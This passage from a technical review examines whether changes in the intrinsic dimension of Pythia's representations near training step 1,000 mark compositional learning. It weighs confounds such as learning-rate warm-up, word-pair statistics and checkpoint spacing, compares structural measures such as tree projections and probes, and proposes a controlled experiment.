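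That inference needs testing. Osman and colleagues didn't try scales below 16, and at 16 a word with only 12 examples is already in the transition, so they never observed the local regime for words with as few examples as those in the shuffled text. The shuffled sentences are also less uniform than the ones in Osman and colleagues' datasets. Nearly a quarter end in "the" (about 1,800 examples) or "then" (about 600), which would tend to raise ID.

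The results for shorter sentences fit the explanation. When Lee and colleagues shuffled five-word sentences, each content word came last in about 40 of them, and 40% of the sentences ended in "the". The difference from coherent text, which has 200 examples per final word, is smaller than it is for 17-word sentences. Shuffling also has close to zero effect on ID for five-word sentences, and the effect grows with sentence length.

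The timing fits less well. The final words are the same at every checkpoint, and even an untrained model starts from a fixed vector for each token, so its representations should already cluster by final word. If clustering were enough to lower the ID of shuffled text, the shuffling collapse would be present from the start of training, but Lee and colleagues first see it at about step 1,000. Final words could still contribute to the collapse, but only if training changes how context moves the vectors within each cluster.

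Final-word diversity is therefore a problem for claim (c) to the extent that the claim relies on shuffling to remove meaning. It doesn't affect the comparison across k, because the coherent datasets all have the same 50 final words, or claim (b), because diversity stays constant during training.

There may be fewer different final tokens than final words. Seventeen of the 50 job names end in "-ologist", such as "biologist" and "ichthyologist". A tokenizer often keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so some of these names may share a last token. If all 17 did, 3,400 of the 10,000 coherent sentences would end in the same token, and there would be at most 34 different final tokens. Lee and colleagues don't report the number of different final tokens. Shared last tokens would make the clusters in the coherent text larger than 200 sentences and increase the contrast with shuffled text,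 at least in early layers, where the vector contains little information from the preceding tokens.

### Warm-up, checkpoint spacing and the choice of axis

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the model's weights. Developers usually raise it gradually from near zero at the start of training, a stage called warm-up. Li and colleagues found that the early collapse in linear dimension coincided with this stage in both Pythia and OLMo-2, so the schedule may also have caused the fall in ID.

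Learning-rate warm-up commonly takes up the first 1% of training. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, so a 1% warm-up would last 1,430 steps. At step 1,000 the learning rate would have reached about 70% of its peak, so the whole fall in ID before that point would have happened while the learning rate was still rising.

That would weaken claim (b). As the steps get larger during warm-up, representations may change faster and benchmark scores may also improve faster, so the two could move together even if neither depended on the other. Warm-up is a weaker explanation for why the representations of sentences and jumbled words start to differ, because the same checkpoint processes both, with the same weights and training history. The schedule might determine when the model begins to distinguish them, but the model must have learned something that lets it do so.

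All three models, despite their different sizes, change near step 1,000, but this agreement does little to rule out the training schedule as the cause. Biderman and colleagues trained them on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size. If the timing depended on the batch size or the most recent training text, all three would change together.

Batch size affects when syntactic attention appears, according to research cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). The paper itself found that the emergence of attention heads that copy repeated text doesn't depend on model size. So even an ability much simpler than composition might appear at the same point in training across model sizes.

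The Pythia models had different peak learning rates, 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the 410-million-parameter model and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. With the same 1,430-step warm-up, the smaller model would reach the larger one's step-1,000 rate by about step 400. If a particular learning rate triggered the change, the change should show up at the smaller model's step-512 checkpoint. Lee and colleagues place it near step 1,000 for all three sizes. This is only weak evidence against such a trigger, because the right learning rate for a model depends on its size, so equal rates needn't have equal effects.

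The gaps between checkpoints also make it hard to establish the order of events. Lee and colleagues place the shuffling collapse just before the sharp rise in benchmark scores, but they have only one checkpoint, at step 1,000, between steps 512 and 2,000. The collapse might have begun at step 550 or step 950, and the rise at step 1,050 or step 1,900, so the two changes could have been nearly simultaneous or more than a thousand steps apart.

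*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports the same problem in tracking how Pythia learns repeated patterns. The public checkpoints were too far apart between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the study trained a new 14-million-parameter model on the same text collection and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The text order and hardware were different, so the timing of events in the new model doesn't automatically apply to the original.

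Lee and colleagues date events in powers of ten, placing the transition at about 10³ steps. A logarithmic axis suits this scale, but it can make a gradual transition look abrupt because it gives steps 1,000 to 10,000 the same width as steps 10 to 100.

Suppose that a quantity grows from 0 towards 1 according to

f(t) = 1 − e^(−t/1,000),

where t is the training step. It grows fastest at the first step and slows down steadily after that, and nothing special happens at step 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the curve has no turning point. On a logarithmic axis it has an S shape. It stays close to zero for the first hundred steps, reaches 0.10 at step 105 and 0.90 at step 2,303, and is steepest at exactly step 1,000.

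Chen and colleagues' rule for finding the sharpest upward bend in a curve gives different answers here depending on how the checkpoints are spaced. Over equal numbers of steps, f increases by less each time, so there is no upward bend. If the step number doubles between checkpoints, f increases by 0.11 from step 128 to step 256 and by 0.17 from step 256 to step 512, so the rule would find an upward bend at step 256. Pythia's checkpoints have both kinds of spacing, so applying the rule to them without correcting for this would mix the two cases.

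A logarithmic axis can change how steep a curve looks, but it can't create a fall followed by a recovery, or make the gap between k = 1 and k = 4 shrink for shuffled text while persisting for coherent text. The axis therefore gives no reason to doubt that the change occurred, but it does give reason to doubt that the change was a phase transition (an abrupt shift from one state to another), and to doubt any argument in claims (b) and (c) that relies on two changes being equally sudden.

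### Word sequences and copying heads

A language model learns which tokens are common and which tend to follow which before it learns anything we would call composition. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tracked this in Pythia with two kinds of artificial text. In unigram text, each token appears as often as it does in real text, but the order is random. In bigram text, each token also depends on the one before it. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the model's loss on these texts, which is lower when the model predicts a text better.

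The loss on unigram text reached its minimum first and then rose somewhat, while the loss on bigram text reached a lower minimum later. We would expect this if the models first learned how common each token is and then how common each pair is. Once a model's predictions depend on the previous token, it predicts randomly ordered text less well.

Shuffled sentences resemble unigram text because both consist of real words in random order. When the loss on unigram text begins to rise, the model must already be processing ordered and jumbled words differently, but it may have learned little more than which kinds of words tend to appear next to each other. In a coherent sentence, an adjective often follows "the" and a noun often follows an adjective. Shuffling breaks these patterns. The split between coherent and shuffled ID near step 1,000 could therefore come from the model learning patterns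 among neighbouring words.

This is the most serious objection to claim (c), because the only disagreement is about what the model learned, not about whether the change in dimension is real or reflects learning. It is compatible with claim (b). Whether it is correct depends on when Pythia learned each of the two kinds of statistics. The study of artificial text shows the order in which Pythia learned them, but not that it learned the second at step 1,000.

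*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports when a different model learned the statistics of short token sequences. By about step 900, the model's predictions were as close as they ever got to the frequencies of token pairs in its training data. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. Steps in two training runs can involve very different amounts of text, so step 900 in this run is not necessarily comparable to Pythia's step 1,000. The order does carry over, with pairs learned before longer sequences.

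The five-word sentences are a problem for this explanation too. Shuffling "The plumber feeds the whale" breaks up pairs of neighbouring words, just as shuffling a longer sentence does. If unexpected pairs were enough to lower ID, five-word sentences should show the collapse, but they don't. The effect could build up as more pairs are broken. Explaining the collapse by lost meaning requires a similar assumption, though, so the results for short sentences don't favour either explanation.

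Models also learn to copy early in training. Some attention heads, called induction heads, learn to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the name "Mary Jones" appears in a passage and "Mary" comes up again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mary" and makes "Jones" a more likely prediction. Induction heads rely on heads in an earlier layer that pass each token information about the one before it. In the model whose stages were dated in steps, the two kinds of head began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

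*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites earlier studies in which induction heads appeared after the model had learned token pairs. The evidence on timing in Pythia is imprecise. Researchers retrained the 14-million-parameter model because the public checkpoints suggested that it learned to continue repeated patterns somewhere around steps 1,000 to 10,000. In the largest Pythia model, the ability to use earlier text to improve predictions seemed to emerge at the same point as a later change in the loss on artificial text, but no step number is given. Copying may therefore have developed during the rise in benchmark scores or some time after it began.

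Copying heads are unlikely to explain the change in ID directly. The word lists for the different slots hardly overlap, so a coherent sentence almost never repeats a content word. This leaves little for a copying head to continue at the job name that ends the sentence. Shuffled sentences that end in "the" are an exception, because "the" has usually occurred earlier, but they make up less than a fifth of the shuffled text.

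The benchmark scores are more open to other explanations. In LAMBADA, the missing last word may already have appeared in the passage, and in a multiple-choice question the right answer may repeat words from the question. A model that had just learned to copy could therefore improve on such tests without any change in how it combines the meanings of words. That is a problem for both claim (b) and claim (c), because the rising scores and the change in ID would then reflect different kinds of learning, linked only by their timing.

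## Do measures of structure date compositional learning better than measures of dimension?

Dimension doesn't show what representations encode, so a model that only stored a list of words could have the same ID as one that combined their meanings. Other measures test whether a model represents a whole as a function of its parts. A change in one of these at a definite point in training would be better evidence for claim (c) than a change in dimension.

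### Rebuilding a phrase from its parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, introduced tree reconstruction error. The researcher chooses a rule for combining vectors, such as addition, and searches for the word vectors that best reproduce the model's vectors for whole phrases under that rule. The error is the average distance that remains:

error = average of δ(*h*, *a* + *n*),

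where *h* is the model's vector for an adjective-noun phrase, *a* and *n* are the fitted vectors for the two words, and δ is a measure of distance.

Suppose a model places four phrases in two dimensions, and the fitted word vectors are (1, 0) for "blue", (3, 1) for "red", (0, 0.5) for "dog" and (0, 3.5) for "cat".

| Phrase | Model's vector | Sum of word vectors | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue dog | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
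| blue cat | (1, 3) | (1, 3.5) | 0.5 |
| red dog | (3, 1) | (3, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| red cat | (3, 5) | (3, 4.5) | 0.5 |

Changing "dog" to "cat" moves the model's vector by 2 when the colour is blue and by 4 when it is red. No choice of word vectors can reproduce both moves, and the lowest possible average error is 0.5. If "red cat" were at (3, 3) instead, the error would be zero.

The combining rule has to be restricted, because if no two phrases have the same analysis into parts, an unrestricted rule can always reproduce every vector exactly. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the method to phrases in language models, but starts from the model's own vectors for the two parts and fits the rule that combines them.

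Addition is the simplest rule, but it gives "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" the same vector. The word-list model that reproduced the ordering of ID across coupling factors represents each sentence as a sum of word vectors, so its tree reconstruction error under addition is zero. A model can therefore have a low error under addition just by recording which words occurred, without any compositional competence.

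Andreas measured the error during the training of a small image network. The network was given two images that shared a visual concept, such as a digit on a black background, and had to decide whether a third image showed the same concept. The error was low at first, rose, and then fell. It correlated with an estimate of how much information the representations contained about their inputs (0.70 over ten training runs). The early error was low because the network gave every input nearly the same vector, which a sum can easily reproduce.

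The same problem appeared when Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. One network described two objects in a short code, and the other had to reconstruct them. Pairs whose codes had lower error tended to show a smaller drop in performance on new objects, but they also tended to perform worse overall, partly because some networks sent the same message for every input. Other pairs performed well on new objects despite a high error.

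*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the error by the error obtained with randomly assigned labels. A ratio near 1 means that the true parts explain the representations no better than random ones.

### What the correction does to a training curve

The correction changes how to interpret the most direct study of language models over training. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as requests for cinema listings, each labelled with three or four concepts such as location or genre. The researchers averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts. Then they left out one combination at a time, used the rest to fit a vector for each concept, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts.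 They did this at six checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models.

Guo and colleagues report the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors for true and shuffled labels. The corrected ratio is the ratio of the two errors, where each error is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Training steps | Error, true labels | Error, shuffled labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.98 |
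| 20,000 | 0.121 | 0.228 | 0.53 |
| 40,000 | 0.123 | 0.228 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.080 | 0.168 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 0.085 | 0.53 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.51 |

The error with true labels rises and then falls, as it did in the image network. After step 20,000, the error with shuffled labels falls at about the same rate, so the ratio of the two errors stays close to one half. The later improvement therefore seems to come from the vectors becoming more alike in general, although Guo and colleagues conclude that compositionality increases steadily with training. On the corrected measure, all the change happened between the start of training and the first checkpoint after it.

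That dates the change only to the first 20,000 steps. In Chen and colleagues' BERT, syntactic attention appeared between steps 20,000 and 30,000, so if the two training set-ups are comparable, this additive structure was in place by the time syntactic attention appeared.

Judging by a second score, training may not have been needed. The actual vector was among the five closest to the prediction for 44% of the combinations before training and 48% at the end. With 90 combinations, guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. Sentences about the same concepts share words, and even a network with random weights gives similar vectors to sentences that share words.

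*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) attributes additive structure to the architecture for a different reason. It found that the embeddings of invented compounds such as "zoodough" can be predicted from their parts ("zoo" and "dough") about as well as those of existing compounds. But the embedding models were already trained, so the result shows that their way of combining parts extends to new words, not that they would combine parts this way without training.

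### Does the computation follow a tree?

Addition doesn't depend on grammatical structure. In a tree-structured computation, a model would combine "red" and "apples" before adding the rest of "red apples are delicious", so its representation of "red apples" would be the same in any sentence. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to test how closely a transformer's computation resembles a tree.

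The method computes two vectors for every run of neighbouring words in a sentence, one using the whole sentence and one with attention to words outside the run blocked. The distance between them measures how much the surrounding words change the run's vector. The method then finds the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance. The tree score is the average total over all possible trees minus this smallest total.

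"Red apples rot" has two possible trees, one grouping "red apples" and the other "apples rot". If context changes the first phrase by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the average over the two trees is 0.3, the best tree has 0.1, and the score is the difference, 0.2. The single words and the full sentence belong to both trees, so they cancel out. A model that ignored context would score zero, because no tree would be better than any other.

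The method needs no annotated grammar, although researchers can compare the best trees with correct parses if they have them. Murty and colleagues trained eight small models on three tasks: translating English sentences into logical formulas (COGS), performing nested operations on lists (M-PCFGSET), and turning questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery). The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight models. On the first two tasks, the trees also became more similar to the correct parses.

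Murty and colleagues then tested whether the tree score predicted accuracy on new combinations. For four-layer models on COGS and GeoQuery, they saved many checkpoints from five training runs. The tree score correlated better with accuracy on new combinations than accuracy on familiar kinds of input did. They left out M-PCFGSET because accuracy on familiar kinds of input already predicted accuracy on new combinations perfectly there.

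The COGS result is not strong evidence, because accuracy on familiar inputs can reach its ceiling early, and any quantity that keeps rising after that will follow later gains in generalisation more closely than accuracy does. The GeoQuery result is harder to explain this way, because the four-layer GeoQuery model was the one whose tree score did not rise over training.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models such as Pythia. When Murty and colleagues trained models to predict hidden words instead, the tree score rose in at most three of five, and the trees never came to resemble correct parses. They suggest the small amount of training data may be the reason.

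### Trees in models that never generalise

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applied the score to an ability that appears late in training. One task was to turn a statement into a question. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the right question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main one works. The training questions were all ones where both rules give the right answer, and the test used questions where only the main-auxiliary rule does.

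The models learned the training task quickly but kept improving on the test long after. Average test accuracy was under 40% when earlier researchers had stopped training, but it approached 90% with longer training. Models of intermediate depth did best and also had the highest tree scores. Weight size and attention sparsity, two other internal properties that researchers had linked to this kind of learning, did not distinguish these models from the others.

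However, the tree score rose over time at every depth, and the trees moved towards correct syntax, even at depths where the models failed to generalise. So although a high final score was a sign that a model generalised, a rising score did not show that it had just learned the rule. The comparison of scores also covered only three depths per task, which is few for a claim about which property predicts success.

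A low tree score can still be evidence that a model uses a shortcut, even when it does well on tests. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes models that were trained to change the tense of a verb and did well on sentences designed to require knowledge of structure. Among these, the models trained to map an input sentence to an output sentence had low tree scores throughout training, probably because they could succeed without identifying the subject. The verb in the test sentences always agreed with the first noun.

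Compositional learning may also have no single date. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models on the question task from 50 random starting points. Every run failed to learn the structural rule when the training data had no centre-embedded sentences. When the data mixed centre-embedded and simpler sentences, some runs settled on the structural rule, some on moving the first auxiliary, and others swung between high and low test accuracy until training ended.

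Loss and accuracy on familiar questions looked similar in all these runs, so neither would have revealed the swings. A change seen in a single Pythia run might likewise happen at a different time, or more than once, if the run were repeated.

### Probes and feature dictionaries

A probe is a small model trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's parse, from another model's representations. Training a new probe at each checkpoint shows when the property becomes readable. The researcher needs correct labels, and also a baseline, because a probe can learn much of the task by itself. For instance, it could identify nouns by memorising that "dog" and "whale" are nouns, which would work on any representation that preserved the words.

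Murty and colleagues ran probes and tree projections on the same checkpoints. The probe's accuracy at producing the correct parse of each sentence levelled off after about 4,000 of 100,000 steps on COGS and 50,000 of 300,000 on M-PCFGSET, while the trees recovered from the model's computation continued to improve. A probe can therefore give a much earlier date for syntax than a tree projection. Information about the parse may be available before the model organises its computation around it. The probe may also have reached the limit of what it could extract. As with the classifiers of Dhar and colleagues, a probe's success would not show that the model uses the information.

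A feature dictionary requires no labels in advance. It is a long list of directions, learned so that adding a few of them together, each with a suitable weight, approximately reproduces any representation:

*h* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … , with most of the weights equal to zero.

Researchers then try to interpret each direction by looking at the inputs that give it a large weight. One direction might get a large weight for plural nouns, for example, and another for words about the sea. To follow a feature through training, researchers have to match directions between checkpoints, since each checkpoint's representations may need a different dictionary.

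Yang Xu and colleagues used feature dictionaries to follow training in a 2025 study. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they found that the features at first resemble noise, then form recognisable groups, such as verbs and nouns, and finally stop changing much. This summary gives the order of the stages but not the training steps at which they occur. The grouping of verbs and nouns is also weak evidence of composition, because a model can tell the two apart by the words that usually appear next to them.

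### Inflection before stable embeddings

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured when models learn grammatical forms and when their word representations stabilize. They used 27 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models and checkpoints of OLMo 3, a newer open model. They conclude that models acquire "morphological and syntactic competence" before stable semantic embeddings.

The grammatical test has about 30 pairs of continuations, with one correct continuation in each pair. After "I love", for example, the model should give "books" a higher probability than "book", each followed by a full stop. For meaning, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each word's vector at a checkpoint and its vector at the end of training. The table converts their token counts for Pythia into steps and adds the change in ID reported by Lee and colleagues.

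| Event in Pythia | Tokens read | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forms start to become more probable | 100 million or fewer | 48 or earlier |
| Shuffling collapse begins | About 2.1 billion | About 1,000 |
| Preference for correct forms levels off | 1–10 billion | 480–4,800 |
| Word vectors start moving towards their final direction | Well over 1 billion | Well after 480 |
| Word vectors settle | Over 100 billion | After 48,000 |

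ID changes roughly when the preference for correct forms is levelling off. This fits the idea that ID responds to grammar, but the range is wide, and the study used no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 3,000 or between 3,000 and 13,000. We can't use OLMo 3 to narrow the range, because its first checkpoint after the start of training is at about 4 billion tokens.

The earliest date is the least convincing because the probability of "books" can start to rise as soon as a model learns that the word is common, even if it knows nothing about plurals. The preference for the correct form over the incorrect one is more informative, and it eventually reached a factor of 30 to 35. But in many of the pairs, such as "I am" and "I are", the correct form is also the more common two-word sequence, so a model could prefer it from word frequencies alone.

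After "This book is", all the models preferred "my" to "mine", which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute to the frequency of "is my". They attribute some models' difficulty with "Smiles indicate happiness" to how often "smiles" and "happy" occur together. We would also expect these failures if the test largely measured word statistics. The test covers little syntax beyond inflection and agreement.

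The measure of meaning, similarity to a word's final vector, shows when the vector stops moving, which could be long after the model has learned what the word means. If training rotated every word's vector by 60 degrees in the same way, each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its earlier position, although the distances between words would be unchanged.

The reported order may therefore come from comparing the start of one kind of change with the end of another. To show that models learn grammar before meaning, a study would need to test both in the same way, for instance by having the model choose between continuations that differ only in meaning.

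### When the researcher knows the grammar

In an artificial language, researchers can check directly whether a model follows each rule. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024, later published at ICLR 2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a small transformer on a language with its own grammar and restrictions on which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes.

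The model learned in three phases. It began to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 training iterations. At about 1,000 iterations, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it got better at putting scrambled sentences in order. From about 10,000, it steadily improved at judging which descriptions suit which entities. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorised pairs could account for at most 20% accuracy at that stage, but the model reached 30–35%, so it must have accepted some correct pairs that it had never seen.

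They explain this last improvement with a network of entities and properties, in which each pair seen in training forms a link. If the model has seen that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "stoic". With few links, the network consists of many small clusters. Above a certain number, most of it suddenly joins into one large cluster, and the model can infer a great many new pairs. Mathematicians call this transition percolation. In a large random network it occurs when the number of links is about

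√(number of entities × number of properties).

For one class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is √162,000, or about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. With four times as many properties, it would double to about 800. If the model learned pairs at a constant rate, this part of the transition would then take twice as long.

Lubana and colleagues found that adding descriptive properties delayed the transition, and they report that the theory predicts the size of the shift. Grammar and the rules for subjects, verbs and objects appeared at the same time as before. This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because changing one part of the data delayed the ability that depends on it and not the others. The theory predicts how the onset moves, but it doesn't by itself date the onset in a model trained on ordinary text.

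The example also shows that handling new pairs doesn't require composition. A program could connect "lawyer" to "stoic" by following chains of co-occurrence, without combining any meanings. That is enough to determine which combinations are allowed in this language, but not to determine what combinations mean in English.

### Which method gives the best date?

The methods differ in what the researcher must know beforehand, how easily surface statistics could produce the same result, and how precisely they have dated a change.

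| Method | What must be known in advance | What surface statistics could imitate | Dating so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Nothing about structure, but comparing coupling factors needs constructed sentences | Shared words and different final words can change it | Near step 1,000 in Pythia, with gaps of 488 steps before and 1,000 after |
| Tree reconstruction error | The parts of each input and a rule for combining them | A list of words has zero error under addition | Within the first 20,000 steps of MultiBERT |
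| Tree projection | Nothing for the score; correct parses to check the trees | Words that depend mainly on frequent neighbours could form stable phrases | A gradual rise, measured every 500 to 3,000 steps |
| Probe | Correct labels | The identity of the words may be enough | Levels off at about step 4,000 on COGS |
| Feature dictionary | Nothing to build it, but someone has to interpret the features | Words with similar neighbours form groups | An order of stages |
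| Tests in a known grammar | The whole grammar | Chains of co-occurrence can produce new pairs | About 100, 1,000 and 10,000 iterations |

None of the internal measures of structure has dated compositional learning more precisely than ID. Tree projections come closest to measuring compositional learning, since they test how a model uses the grouping of words, but their score rises gradually, even in models that fail to generalise. The clearest dates come from the artificial language, where Lubana and colleagues tested the model's output instead of inferring its abilities from its representations.

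These studies also don't show whether the measures agree with ID, because none of them computed ID on the same checkpoints as tree reconstruction error, tree projections or feature dictionaries. Lee and colleagues cite the two tree measures as earlier work on structure in representations, but they compare ID with benchmark scores and compressed file size. Chen and colleagues came closest, tracking ID in BERT alongside attention between grammatically related words.

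Pythia's public checkpoints would allow a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues' sentences have known slots, so tree reconstruction error would be easy to compute for them. If the corrected error had already levelled off by step 512, while ID still changed near step 1,000, the change in ID could not mark when the model began to represent sentences as sums of their words. It might still mark when word order started to matter, which a tree projection might detect but addition can't.

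## What experiment would separate compositional learning from surface statistics?

No study discussed so far has measured ID, knowledge of word strings and the ability to handle new combinations at the same checkpoints. An experiment that did could keep the basic plan of Lee and colleagues, who compared free with coupled words and coherent with shuffled order, but it would need different sentences because theirs differ in too many ways at once.

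### Coupling words that are far apart

The test sentences could all follow this template, in which 12 of the 17 words vary:

*The tired young baker praised the short blond pilot and blamed the quiet old French judge yesterday.*

Each varying word comes from its own list of 50 single-token words, so all sentences have the same number of tokens. A sample of 10,000 sentences uses each word exactly 200 times, whether the words are free or coupled.

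All the sentences end in "yesterday", even when the other words are scrambled. Osman and colleagues showed that the number of different final words can reverse an ID comparison, and using a single final word avoids that problem. Any differences between the last vectors must then come from the earlier words. Repeating the experiment with "today" or "again" would show whether the result depends on the adverb.

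Unlike in the original grammar, all three participants are people, so any of them could praise or blame any other. The reader can tell who praised whom only from the order.

The experiment can keep a model from responding to shared runs of words by coupling words six slots apart, so that "tired" always comes with "pilot" and "young" always comes with "blamed". Sentences then share as many words as when neighbours are coupled, but the shared words are scattered. Any run of up to six varying words is as rare as in free text.

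A stricter version makes every pair of words independent and restricts only groups of three. With two adjectives, two nouns and two verbs, for example, the dataset would contain only these sentences:

- blue dog runs
- blue cat talks
- red dog talks
- red cat runs

Every adjective occurs with every noun and every verb, and every noun occurs with every verb. But any two of the three words determine the third, so there are two degrees of freedom instead of three. With lists of 50, the experimenter can number the words in each list from 0 to 49 and make the third number the sum of the first two, subtracting 50 if the sum is 50 or more. If the experimenter applies this rule to slots 1, 5 and 9, then 2, 6 and 10, and so on, the frequencies of all runs of up to eight varying words stay the same.

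| Dataset | Degrees of freedom | Occurrences of a given neighbouring pair in 10,000 sentences | Words shared with the closest match (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 12 | About 4 | 3.5 |
| Neighbours coupled | 6 | About 200 if coupled | 5.6 |
| Distant pairs coupled | 6 | About 4 | 5.6 |
| Distant groups of three | 8 | About 4 | 4.1 |

The second and third datasets have the same degrees of freedom and the same overlap, so comparing them directly tests the effect of word strings. The groups of three come closest to isolating the effect of degrees of freedom, but they remove only four of the twelve, so the ID gap is likely to be small. Failing to find a gap would be only weak evidence that degrees of freedom have no effect.

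With six or more degrees of freedom, a sample of 10,000 will almost never contain a duplicate, and the experimenter can replace any that occur.

### Scrambling every sentence in the same way

Lee and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence separately, so sentences with similar words usually ended up with different word orders. A model that has begun to encode word order may place such sentences far apart, which could shrink the gap between free and coupled text even if the model has learned nothing about meaning.

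Scrambling every sentence in the dataset into the same order avoids this. For example, every sentence could follow the pattern "judge the and short blamed French tired praised young the pilot old baker the blond quiet yesterday". The scrambled set then has the same degrees of freedom as the original, and sentences that share a word still share it in the same position. One order might be unusually easy or hard for the model, so the experimenter should average over perhaps 20 orders, all chosen to keep former neighbours and coupled words apart.

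Scrambling also creates unlikely word pairs, such as "the and". A partial scramble helps separate this effect from the loss of meaning. Cutting the first 16 words into four blocks of four and rearranging the blocks gives "praised the short blond quiet old French judge the tired young baker pilot and blamed the yesterday". This keeps 12 of the 15 original adjacent pairs, compared with 8 for blocks of two.

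If unlikely pairs of adjacent words caused the change in ID, and each broken pair contributed equally, shuffling blocks of four words would produce about a fifth of the effect of a full scramble, and shuffling blocks of two about half. If the model were responding to who praised and blamed whom, both shuffles should have a large effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because the longer blocks keep phrases such as "quiet old French judge" intact, and these still have a compositional meaning.

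### Nonsense words and embedded clauses

Replacing the content words with invented ones, as in "the wuggish blick daxed the torly fep", keeps the grammar but removes familiar word meanings. If intrinsic dimension (ID) changed in the same way and at the same time for these sentences as for real ones, the change would reflect grammar, or patterns of word endings and small words such as "the", rather than the combination of known meanings.

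Other researchers have used invented words to check whether seeing words in pretraining inflates test scores, with mixed results. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced words such as "manage" with "blicke" and reported that its conclusions held. But in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), the scores of pretrained models fell drastically when the test used words they hadn't seen, while models without pretraining did as well as before. The drop may mean that some of the pretrained models' apparent skill came from earlier exposure to the words, or only that these models handle unfamiliar words poorly. Nonsense sentences are therefore better as a control than as the main test.

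The experiment could be extended to recursive sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, a case Lee and colleagues left for future work. Baroni and colleagues have suitable sentences, matched chains of clauses joined by "and" or "that", but they measured only finished models. Running these sentences through earlier checkpoints would show when the measurements for the two versions diverge, and whether this happens before or after the model learns that such chains use "that" less often than "and".

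### What COGS, SLOG and BLiMP can contribute

The experiment also needs to measure the ability itself, and existing benchmarks provide only part of what it requires.

In *COGS* (2020), a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the test sentences differ systematically from the training sentences. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of COGS's 21 categories put new words into existing structures, and only three require new structures. SLOG, a later benchmark, adds 17 structural categories with 1,000 test sentences each, covering deeper embedding, modifiers in new positions and questions with words such as "who".

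In the original COGS experiments, models did worse on new structures than on new word placements, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that a model can handle the word placements by learning to fill fixed templates. A model could therefore score well on COGS overall and still fail on new structures.

A low score is also hard to interpret. In one COGS test, a model that has seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects has to process them as subjects. Almost no models succeed, but *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the output formulas strongly affect the results. A model may work out the meaning but fail to write it in the required notation.

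The main obstacle with Pythia is that its checkpoints don't produce these formulas. A researcher would have to train each checkpoint on COGS first, and that training could teach the ability the test is supposed to detect.

BLiMP avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities a model already assigns to pairs of sentences. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which introduces a Romanian counterpart, reports that people checked five pairs from each English set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of those pairs, and individual raters agreed with it in 88.6% of their judgements.

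Comparing probabilities within a pair works only if the two sentences convey nearly the same message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence *s* as

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*),

where *m* is a possible message, *g* records whether the speaker follows the grammar, and the sum covers all combinations of the two. If both sentences convey the same message, P(*m*) affects them equally and the comparison reflects grammar. Otherwise a likely message can outweigh an error. GPT-2, an older language model, found the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" less surprising than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly talk about one moon.

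A model can also pick the correct sentence using only short word sequences. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) contains over 12,000 sentence pairs in 33 languages, built around words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation. "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" isn't. A simple model that predicts each word from at most four preceding words chose the correct sentence in 63% of pairs on average. Twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs the simple model got right and 87.7% on the others. This difference was 13.1 percentage points for the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 2.8 for the version with 27 billion.

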